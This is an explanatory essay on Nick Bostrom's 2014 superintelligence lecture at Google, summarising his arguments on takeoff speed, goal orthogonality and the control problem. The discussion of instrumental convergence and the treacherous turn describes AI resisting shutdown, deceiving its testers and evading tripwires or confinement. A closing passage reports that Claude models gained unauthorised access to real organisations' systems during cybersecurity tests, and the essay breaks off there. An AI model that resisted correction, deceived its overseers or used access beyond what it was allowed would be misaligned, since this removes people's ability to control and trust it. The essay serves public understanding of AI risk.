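# Nick Bostrom's 2014 lecture on superintelligence at Google

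## The event at Google and how the book was presented there

On Thursday 11 September 2014 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a lecture at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, about his new book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He discussed machines that might one day think far better than people, and whether people could keep control of them. Google recorded the lecture for Authors@Google, its series of talks by visiting writers, and posted the video on YouTube eleven days later. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist on Google's staff, was the first audience member to speak.

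### Bostrom and his subject

In 2014 Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded at the university in 2005. He had studied physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic as well as philosophy, and had about 200 publications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, listed the five areas of his best-known work in its notice *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014). They are existential risk, the simulation argument (that we may be living inside a computer simulation), anthropics (how to reason from evidence that only exists because observers do), the impacts of future technology, and what consequentialist ethics implies for global strategy.

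Bostrom came to these questions through transhumanism, a movement whose supporters hope to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and other limits of the human body. Khatchadourian (2015) writes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, that Bostrom joined an online group of transhumanists in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. He has never been an opponent of technology, though someone who knew him only through the book might think he was.

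Bostrom's work on existential risk led to the book. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Part of his case is that humanity's survival so far is not reassuring, because nobody survives extinction to learn from it, and any species will have survived until the moment it dies out. The rest is about the size of the loss, which in his view includes everyone who might have lived afterwards.

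Bostrom has estimated how much good it would do to reduce existential risk. As Khatchadourian reports the calculation, if there is a one per cent chance of a future in which digital minds thrive across the cosmos, then making an existential catastrophe less likely by just 10⁻²⁰ (a billionth of a billionth of one per cent) would do as much good as saving a billion people alive today, a hundred billion times over. The two probabilities multiply to 10⁻²², so a result of 10²⁰ lives implies a future with about 10⁴² of them. The result is so large almost entirely because the imagined future is so large, and a reader who gives little weight to people who may never exist will get a very different answer.

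*Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a broader book on existential risks. Bostrom had sketched other chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the AI chapter kept growing, and eventually he pasted it into a new file. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, ten days before the Google lecture.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. IBM's chess program lacked this breadth. It had defeated the champion Garry Kasparov but, as Khatchadourian remarks, could not beat a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe. The definition concerns only what a system can do, not whether it has consciousness or emotions.

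The book's central question is whether such a system would use its abilities in ways that people could not control. Bostrom introduces it with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper. They expect an owl egg to be so hard to find that they put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) describes the book as covering the future of AI and related technologies and the risks they may pose to human civilisation.

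Few of the ideas in the book were new. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academic life. Bostrom openly acknowledges that the book is speculative. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes, and he adds in an endnote that he does not know which ones.

### The lecture and the tour

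The date and hour of the Google lecture, 1 pm, come from the tour schedule of the Future of Humanity Institute. Mountain View was the second-last stop on the American leg:

| Date (September 2014) | Place | Host or venue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Washington, DC | Noblis |
| 4 | Boston | Future of Life Institute and Harvard Effective Altruism |
| 8 | Chicago | Chicago Council on Science and Technology |
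| 9, afternoon | Seattle | Microsoft Research |
| 9, evening | Seattle | Town Hall Seattle (sold out) |
| 11 | Mountain View | Google |
| 12 | Berkeley | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

After the Google lecture, Bostrom made appearances in London, Cologne, Cheltenham and Oxford by mid-October. He had also taken part in an earlier Google event that year. His institute's records list him at Google@Thought in Brussels in March 2014, months before the book came out, but do not give his topic (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

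The video appeared on 22 September. Two days later, the blog Integral Options reproduced its accompanying text in the post *Nick Bostrom* (2014), which names Boris Debic as the host. A listener who collected recordings from the tour put the start of the questions at 45 minutes and 14 seconds. The listener described the lectures as a very condensed summary of the book, roughly the same each time, with nothing new for anyone who had read it, and recommended the questions instead.

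That is one listener's impression, but it is plausible, because Bostrom had seven engagements in ten days and few authors rewrite a lecture at that pace. The same listener recorded that questions began at about 51 minutes in Oxford and 53 in Berkeley, so the Google audience got a slightly shorter talk before questions. Introductions could account for most of the difference. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, introduced Bostrom at Berkeley. In his endorsement of the book, Russell called AI's future impact "perhaps the most important issue the human race has ever faced".

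The Berkeley lecture also provides the closest written guide to what Bostrom argued at Google, since the Google lecture seems to have no published transcript. He spoke at Berkeley the following evening, in a room for 150 people, and MIRI (2014) announced that C-SPAN's BookTV had made a video and a transcript available. The other written source for his case is the book. It is reasonable to assume that he made much the same case in the Google lecture, but that assumption does not extend to the discussion afterwards, which depended on who was in the room.

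### Google's position in AI

Many of those people worked for a company with a large and growing stake in the technology. On 27 January 2014 Google had confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a British AI start-up. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a report by the news agency AFP, gave the rumoured price as between $400 million and $500 million. DeepMind's founders had set out to build a general artificial intelligence, and so far they had produced a program that played video games. In 2013 they published a test in which the system played seven classic Atari games, told only to improve its score. It outperformed all previous algorithms on six of them and played three at a superhuman level.

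One method had handled several different games without a programmer writing a strategy for each. This was a small step towards the breadth that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, but was far from meeting that definition.

Khatchadourian reports that DeepMind attached two unusual conditions to its sale to Google. Google could never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it drew closer to real artificial intelligence. In a newsletter early in 2014, MIRI still treated the board as a rumour. It also pointed out that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took the risks of AI quite seriously.

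Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief founder, was still setting up the board in December 2014, according to an MIT Technology Review profile quoted by 9to5Google. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he told the magazine, laughing, and added that the company was "on the first rungs of the ladder". So when Bostrom came to Mountain View, DeepMind's founders had already obtained a promise of special oversight for the kind of system he was worried about, but Google had apparently not yet put that oversight in place.

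DeepMind was only part of Google's effort. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had understood early on that the company's mission required solving fundamental problems in AI. By the time of Khatchadourian's profile Google had bought seven robotics companies and several firms in machine intelligence, and may have employed more holders of doctorates in deep learning than anyone else. (Deep learning trains layered networks of simple computing units to find patterns in large amounts of data.)

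Kurzweil had worked at Google since December 2012. Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) reported that he would work on machine learning and language processing, and mentioned his prediction that computers would be as clever as people by 2029. His 2005 best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*, had predicted that humans and machines would merge. An audience at Google therefore included at least one prominent person who already believed that human-level AI was coming soon.

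### Framing the book for technologists

The text that Google published with the video opens with two questions: what happens when machines surpass humans in general intelligence, and "Will artificial agents save or destroy us?" According to the text, humans dominate the planet because of certain capabilities of their brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Gorillas are in trouble although very few humans wish them harm, so the comparison would apply even if the machines did not hate anyone.

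But people have an advantage that gorillas, which did not design human beings, lacked. In the words of the description, "we get to make the first move." People would build the "seed" AI, an initial system able to improve itself, and so would choose the starting conditions for everything that followed. The description closes this discussion with the question of how one could achieve "a controlled detonation".

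The metaphor of a controlled explosion turns a question about humanity's fate into something closer to a design problem. People who set off a controlled explosion do the safety work beforehand, by choosing the charge and the site, because they cannot adjust anything after detonation. The metaphor fits only if machine intelligence would grow explosively. If it developed over decades, its makers would have time to see what had gone wrong and several chances to correct it, so the metaphor would be misleading.

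The evidence strongly suggests that this passage was not written for Google's engineers. The book's page at an Oxford research centre, Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), includes the lines about the gorillas, the first move and the controlled detonation in nearly the same words. A notice for the day of publication, from Oxford Martin School (2014), already included the last two more than two months before the Google lecture. The school used the passage again to advertise Bostrom's talk there in October. Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014) shows that the two opening questions also appeared in the notice for the Harvard lecture, a week before the Google one.

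Google used the book's general publicity text, though its version differs slightly from Oxford's. The Oxford text includes a line about animals with stronger muscles and sharper claws, which Google's lacks, and the sentence about the seed AI is worded a little differently. But Google's exact wording of that sentence also appears in a catalogue entry for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

The audience did change from one stop to the next, and so did the meaning of "we". People at a public lecture in Oxford would have taken the word to mean humanity. In Mountain View, some listeners could take it to mean themselves, since Google had just paid several hundred million dollars for a company that aimed to build general AI.

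Bostrom clearly fitted his message to technologists in 2015, when he spoke to a hall full of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. According to Khatchadourian, who travelled there with him, Bostrom began by trying to assure them that his concern did not come from Ludditism. He told them it "would be tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, because humanity needed it to realize its long-term potential. He avoided talk of existential risk and instead pressed them on the danger of building an AI without regard to its ethical design.

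The written records of the Google lecture contain no such reassurance. Bostrom may have offered one in passing, but the publicity in Mountain View mentioned the possible destruction of humanity in its second sentence, whereas he avoided the subject at the Royal Society in London. This difference is hard to attribute to the audience's employer, because Google employees were prominent at the Royal Society too. Hassabis spoke there, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning who then worked for Google.

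A likelier reason is that Bostrom had become more careful about how researchers heard him. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that serious academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for "flaky, crackpot" types. By 2015 his book had also helped polarise the debate, and many prominent AI researchers considered his views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. Khatchadourian found him thinking about how to frame his message. Bostrom said he dwelt on danger because there was more to say about the pitfalls, and because describing them was more useful than furnishing "the great palace a thousand years from now".

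At the Royal Society, a man in the audience objected that people could not control even basic computer worms, so they would have to work with, or for, a highly adaptive and distributed AI, and could not necessarily contain it. Bostrom admitted to being "a little frustrated". He answered that some people thought the problem hopeless and others thought it so easy that it would solve itself, and that both groups had found a reason to make no effort now.

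## Bostrom's case: routes to superintelligence and the speed of the transition

Bostrom urged people to start work on the problem early because he thought they might have very little time later. In *Superintelligence* he argues that machines can become far more intelligent than any person, and that progress from roughly human level upwards could be quick. He has much better support for the first claim than for the second.

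### The five routes

In the book, Bostrom examines five possible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines.

On the AI route, programmers could write a seed AI instead of a finished superintelligence. It would improve at first by trial and error and with their help, and later understand its own workings well enough to design better algorithms. If each version can design a better successor, the result is recursive self-improvement. Bostrom considered this route hard to forecast because a project might achieve almost nothing until somebody supplied the last missing component. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would soon have the right insight and write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer.

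Whole brain emulation, running a detailed computer model of a scanned human brain, would take more equipment but less insight, because nobody would have to understand how thinking works. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with electron microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run the network, using models of how each type of neuron behaves. As of 2014, nobody had emulated any brain. Biologists had mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by the mid-1980s, but they still did not know how strong the connections were, or which of them excite and which inhibit. Bostrom was confident that this route would not succeed within fifteen years.

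Bostrom thought biological enhancement would work, but slowly. His main example was choosing among embryos during fertility treatment. He estimated that picking the best of ten for intelligence would add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and picking the best of a hundred only about 18.8. Selection over several generations would achieve more. Scientists might compress those generations into a few years by growing sperm and eggs from the embryos' stem cells, but the children would still need about twenty years to grow up. He expected little effect on society before the middle of the century, and only relatively weak forms of superintelligence even then.

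Brain implants looked less promising to Bostrom. Surgery carries risks that a healthy person has little reason to accept, and the human eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. People are limited by how fast they can make sense of information, and a device that did this for them would itself be a general AI. On networks and organisations, he estimated that humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, capacity doubles in 35 years.

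Bostrom is more confident that superintelligence can be reached because there are several routes to it. If one is blocked, others remain, and cleverer people or better institutions would also speed up work on AI. But the five routes are less independent than they seem. Bostrom himself says that a really powerful brain implant would need general AI inside it, and that the most plausible scenario in which the Internet "wakes up" also ends in general AI.

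### Why machines could go furthest

His case for machines begins with physics. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while computers can send them at the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. Owners of software can copy it, edit it and transfer what one copy has learned to all the others.

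These advantages correspond to different ways of being superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people, as people think better than chimpanzees.

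The comparison with neurons shows that there is much room above the human level, but not how much intelligence extra hardware would add. In his review, Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Bengio added that human intelligence may face the same wall, which might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then end up about as clever as people, with faster access to knowledge.

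In June 2026 Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, a 57-page report by a team that included co-founder Shane Legg. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the report's central judgement is that growing computing power would produce superintelligence even if individual models never got beyond human level. A thousand copies, multiplying tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years. In Bostrom's terms that is a collective superintelligence, and he had doubts about how much adding members could achieve. Large groups do well on problems they can split into parts, but he did not think an office full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

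### From the village idiot to the genius

Bostrom's best-known image of the transition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. People tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. If the line also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two are almost at the same point.

In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom used the physicist Ed Witten as his example of a genius. He described AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then a chimpanzee after many more, then the village idiot, and passing Witten "a few moments later". "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. To support this, he compared Witten's brain with that of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols. Witten's brain is a somewhat larger version of Kanzi's, and only about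 250,000 generations separate each of them from their common ancestor, too few for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. Bostrom concluded that fairly small changes took our lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles.

If this is right, people will get little warning. AI would look stupid by human standards for decades, then cross the whole human range in a short time. Anyone who waited to prepare until a machine was as capable as a dull adult would start too late.

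But a short distance on the line need not mean a short time. Chess programs were playing in tournaments against human amateurs in the late 1960s, and took about thirty more years to beat the world champion. Using a single line is also a problem because Bostrom himself expected AIs to have very different strengths and weaknesses from people. He remarked that we could infer nothing about what a machine could do from an IQ score of 6,455. A system that is far above Witten at one task and below a child at another has no obvious place on the line, and its makers may see conflicting signs of its ability for years.

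### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology of 2014, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of humanity. How long AI takes to reach that starting point is a separate question, on which experts disagreed widely.

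A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one solution after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so governments could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so everything would depend on earlier preparations.

Nothing comparable has ever happened. Bostrom acknowledges that the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries and the Agricultural Revolution took longer, but he considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. In the book, he says he cannot exclude a slow takeoff. He was blunter in a 2014 talk at the Royal Society of Arts in London, quoted in 33rd Square's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence*. He said people should take seriously scenarios of minutes, hours or days as well as a few years, but "I don't see it taking decades."

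His reasoning starts from a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Early on, nearly all of the effort comes from human engineers. Later the system may contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, which Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, any gain in intelligence also increases the effort that produces the next gain.

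A small example shows how much this feedback can do. Suppose intelligence I starts at 1, time t is in years, and the system supplies all the effort, so O = I.

- If recalcitrance stays constant at 2, then dI/dt = 0.5·I. The solution is I = e^(0.5t), which doubles about every 1.4 years.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with R = 2/I, then dI/dt = 0.5·I². The solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.5t), which grows without bound as t approaches 2.
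- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, with R = 2I, then dI/dt = 0.5. The solution is I = 1 + 0.5t, a straight line.

| Years | Recalcitrance rises | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20.00 |

All three systems improve themselves, but only one undergoes an intelligence explosion. After six months they are within 7 per cent of one another, so a system's makers could hardly tell from early measurements which kind they had. The timing also depends on how steeply recalcitrance falls. If it fell only as the tenth root of intelligence, growth would still become infinite mathematically, but after 20 years instead of two.

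The formula amounts to a definition of recalcitrance. Anyone who knows the effort and the improvement can calculate recalcitrance afterwards, but the formula does not show how it will behave. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms, which is hard to do. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), part of an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on the book, a participant asked how to compare two computers. One might be twice as clever because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or cleverer by a fixed amount because it predicts the weather a few days further ahead. The choice of scale can make the same progress look exponential or linear.

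Bostrom's own illustration uses falling recalcitrance. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing, which implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. He then adds the system's own effort, which shortens the next doubling to 7.5 months and increases capability a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. The arithmetic is correct, but chipmakers did not achieve their historical pace with constant effort. Because they employed far more researchers in 2014 than in the early 1970s, recalcitrance must have fallen less steeply than the illustration assumes.

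### Would recalcitrance fall?

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might drop around the human level. One key insight might arrive after everything else is in place. The project might be able to buy thousands of times more computing power as soon as its program worked. Or the system might have a large store of text still to read. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads enormously faster, and gets through the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. He calls such unused reserves of hardware and content overhangs.

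Participants in Grace's reading group found this argument weak. A machine that could read that fast would presumably have read most of the Internet before reaching human level, and developers would already have bought plenty of hardware if hardware helped. One could reply that a less capable system might be unable to read at all, but then the sudden appearance of that ability would need explaining.

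Later events favour the critics on this point. Developers of large language models trained them on huge amounts of Internet text from the beginning, long before the models could do skilled work, and spent heavily on computing power as they went. They used up much of both reserves while the models were still improving, which leaves a late insight and growth in effort as the remaining reasons to expect a fast transition.

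Effort may not be enough either. Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it." If Hanson is right, a single project would have to outdo the rest of the world at very many separate tasks.

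### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Hanson's objection matters because Bostrom goes on to argue that one project could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. If the project used that advantage to put a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, the result would be a singleton. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a democratic world government.

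Bostrom looked at six technologies that the great powers competed to develop in the twentieth century, including nuclear bombs and satellites. The second power to succeed was between one month (human spaceflight) and sixty months (missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads) behind the first. A takeoff of a few days is shorter than any of these gaps, so the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second began.

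A moderate takeoff could have the same result. Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with its nearest rival six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. But if the rival is two months behind, it passes the crossover in month 11, before the leader has finished.

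Rivals can shorten the gap by copying published ideas, hiring staff or stealing code, and in late 2026 the leading developers were closely matched. A government might also seize a project that seemed close to success, and Bostrom expected governments to try. Superior intelligence does not immediately give power over the physical world. Bostrom himself notes that growth that depends on building factories or computers takes longer than growth in software.

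A project with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected the proposal. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI might have fewer reasons to hold back. A state will rarely risk all its territory for a small chance of gaining much more, and conspirators have to fear one another, but these constraints may not apply to a single artificial agent. This argument depends on the AI's goals, which are part of the control problem.

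### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 developers could check one part of the speed claim directly. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, progress should accelerate unless recalcitrance rises too.

In an interview that appeared on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps researchers build its successors, as a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim that the process runs on its own.

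The words "major factor" don't specify how large the effect is, and AI can do a large part of the work without making the whole process much faster. According to Faisal, AI systems help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug their successors. If such steps took a quarter of the time, a machine that did them instantly would make the whole process only a third faster. People would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the schedule is poor evidence that ability is growing faster.

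According to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had gone further in September, writing that progress had clearly accelerated since the summer and that AI's growing role in AI development was an important cause. He was then arguing for a slowdown, and critics suspected the big laboratories of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

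Both men spoke of AI that takes part in the research, which falls short of Bostrom's crossover, where a system contributes more than all the people who work on it. According to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, many AI researchers and entrepreneurs nevertheless believe that AI will take off as it gets better at improving itself. Naam himself is sceptical.

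Whether the record up to late 2026 counts against a fast takeoff depends on when Bostrom's takeoff begins. If it began when AI systems first matched skilled people at a wide range of office work, it did not finish within hours or days, but a moderate takeoff is still possible. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that the takeoff begins only when a system can do AI research without people, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that DeepMind had built such a system.

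## Bostrom's case: the control problem and what to do about it

A lead large enough to dominate the world would be a disaster even for the winners if their machine did not do what they intended. Bostrom uses "the control problem" to mean the question of how they could ensure that it does. As in his comparison with the gorillas, the machine could be dangerous without being malicious.

### Why intelligence would not bring good goals

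Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, a machine far cleverer than any person would not necessarily be wiser, or see for itself that it should not hurt anyone. Better planning gives a machine no reason to change what it is planning for, just as a chess program can keep improving without ever acquiring a reason to lose on purpose.

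Some philosophers believe that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom answers that a system might lack whatever this kind of understanding requires and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. John Searle, a philosopher known for arguing that computers do not really understand anything, attacked the book on different grounds that autumn. In *Science AMA Series*, a Reddit question session held the same month as the Google lecture, Bostrom replied that superintelligent computers "could still be dangerous" whether or not they were "really" intelligent.

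The thesis concerns only what is possible. Developers who train a machine on human writing might well produce one with fairly human aims, and the thesis doesn't make that unlikely. Bostrom therefore needs a further argument to show that a wide range of goals would be dangerous.

### Aims that most agents would share

That argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. The book lists five such aims:

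- survival, because a machine that no longer runs cannot work towards its goal
- keeping its final goal unchanged, because a future version that wanted something else would abandon the present goal
- greater intelligence, which improves its decisions
- better technology, which lets it achieve more with what it has
- resources, such as energy, materials and money

A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of calculating digits of pi would both have a reason to stop people from shutting them down. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview that appeared thirteen days after the Google lecture, Bostrom (2014) rejected the idea that people could simply switch off a superintelligent agent, because it would foresee the attempt and take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch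 at the back of the neck.

These aims matter most to an agent with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it. A machine whose only goal is to finish a small job by noon gains little from a new power station and loses nothing if someone turns it off afterwards. Much of the danger therefore depends on which agents companies choose to build. Companies have a commercial reason to build the riskier kind, because customers will pay more for a system that can run a project for months.

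### How a harmless goal could end in disaster

Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as material. Limiting the number would not necessarily help. After making a million paperclips, the agent might keep building equipment to check its count because it could never be entirely sure the count was right. Bostrom said in the interview that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications.

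On Reddit, Bostrom named three kinds of failure from the book. In infrastructure profusion, a machine turns enormous resources into equipment for some modest end. In perverse instantiation, it satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate, as when a machine meant to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins. Mind crime would occur if a machine simulated people in enough detail to make them conscious and then deleted them.

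Bostrom thinks such a clever machine would probably realise what its makers had meant. But it would pursue the goal they had actually given it, and would consider what they meant only if that helped it achieve that goal.

Choosing a better goal is also difficult. When a Reddit user asked for examples of robustly positive goals, Bostrom replied that it was "surprisingly hard" to think of one that people could be certain about. He suggested making people kinder, increasing collective wisdom and finding better ways to promote peace and compromise, but called these only "fairly" robust.

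### Why good behaviour in tests may prove little

Bostrom argues that testing a machine in a safe place may not reveal its goals, because a machine with bad goals would have a reason to pass. While it is weak, people can alter it or shut it down, so cooperating serves its goals better than openly resisting. Once it is strong enough to resist successfully, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

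Passing a test is weaker evidence of good goals if a machine with bad goals can understand the test and pass it too. Suppose developers think good and bad goals are equally likely, and a machine with good goals passes 99 times in 100. If a machine with bad goals passes only half the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals from 50 to 66 per cent. If the machine with bad goals understands the test and also passes 99 times in 100, the probability stays at 50 per cent, however many tests the machine passes.

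One objection is that machines would presumably deceive people clumsily before they could do it well, and developers could learn from the failures. A fast takeoff would leave little time for that, and developers who simply penalise every deception they catch may end up with a machine that deceives them undetected. But if progress is gradual and developers treat early failures as warnings, the treacherous turn is much less likely to surprise them.

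### Two families of answers

Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

| Family | Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Confinement | Seal the system off and restrict its contact with the world | Somebody has to read its output, and it may manipulate that person |
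| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation pay, for example with rewards that its makers control | It may seize the rewards once it is strong enough |
| Capability control | Limiting abilities | Give it slow hardware or little information | A system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down at signs of danger | It may work out where the tripwires are |
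| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down the rules or goals it must follow | Human values are too complicated to write down without serious errors |
| Motivation selection | Modest goals | Have it aim only at a narrow task with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Have it work out what people would want on reflection, and pursue that | Its makers must still describe the process correctly, and people may not agree even on reflection |
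| Motivation selection | An already humane mind | Start from a mind with decent motives, such as an emulated person, and enhance it | Its motives may change as its intelligence grows |

Bostrom sees capability control as only a temporary help. A superintelligence with no influence on the world is useless, so its makers will eventually have to rely on its motives. He is most interested in choosing those motives through indirect normativity, because it leaves room for correction. On Reddit he called preserving the possibility of "moral growth" one of the core challenges, and wanted to avoid "locking in all our current misconceptions". If people of an earlier century had permanently fixed a superintelligence's values, those values might have included acceptance of slavery.

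The computer scientist Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disagreed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build in. He proposed that developers pick admirable people who are dead and well documented, and instruct the machine to do nothing those people would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could certainly work out their opinions. This makes the content of ethics much easier to specify, but Bostrom can reply that the developers must still make the machine care about the instruction.

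### The advice, and what it asks of a company

Bostrom's main advice is to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he urged people to expand the tiny field that studied it. He wanted talented people, mainly from mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy, to be in place by the time the challenge became clearer. Google employed many such people in 2014 and could easily have moved some of them to the problem. It would face a harder decision later if it had a working system but no good reason to think it safe, because it would then have to leave the system unused. DeepMind's founders had wanted an ethics board for that sort of decision.

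He also recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. People can rarely prevent a technology permanently, but they can often influence which technologies arrive first. A company that followed this advice would put more money into methods of control, publish the results freely, and be slower to publish work that mainly made its systems more capable. The two kinds of work overlap, though, because a method that makes a system follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Bostrom did not ask companies to stop. In the September interview he called the question of stopping "somewhat idle", because people in many fields and countries had strong incentives to continue.

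Races between projects would make all of this harder. On his website, Bostrom describes a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, himself and Carl Shulman in which competitors "skimp on safety precautions to get there first". If full precautions would delay the leading project by ten months, and it is three months ahead of a rival that takes none, it can take less than a third of them before it falls behind. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's progress. For Google, avoiding a race would mean working with companies it normally competes with.

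Finally, Bostrom holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In the book, he suggests that a company could promise to share with everyone any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs the company almost nothing while such profits are unlikely. It also gives rivals less reason to race, since they lose less by coming second if they share in the result. But nobody can be sure that a company would keep the promise once it had made the money.

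### The intrusions of 2026

AI systems in 2026 were capable enough to show how some of these methods fail in practice. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret information on a target machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left a connection open.

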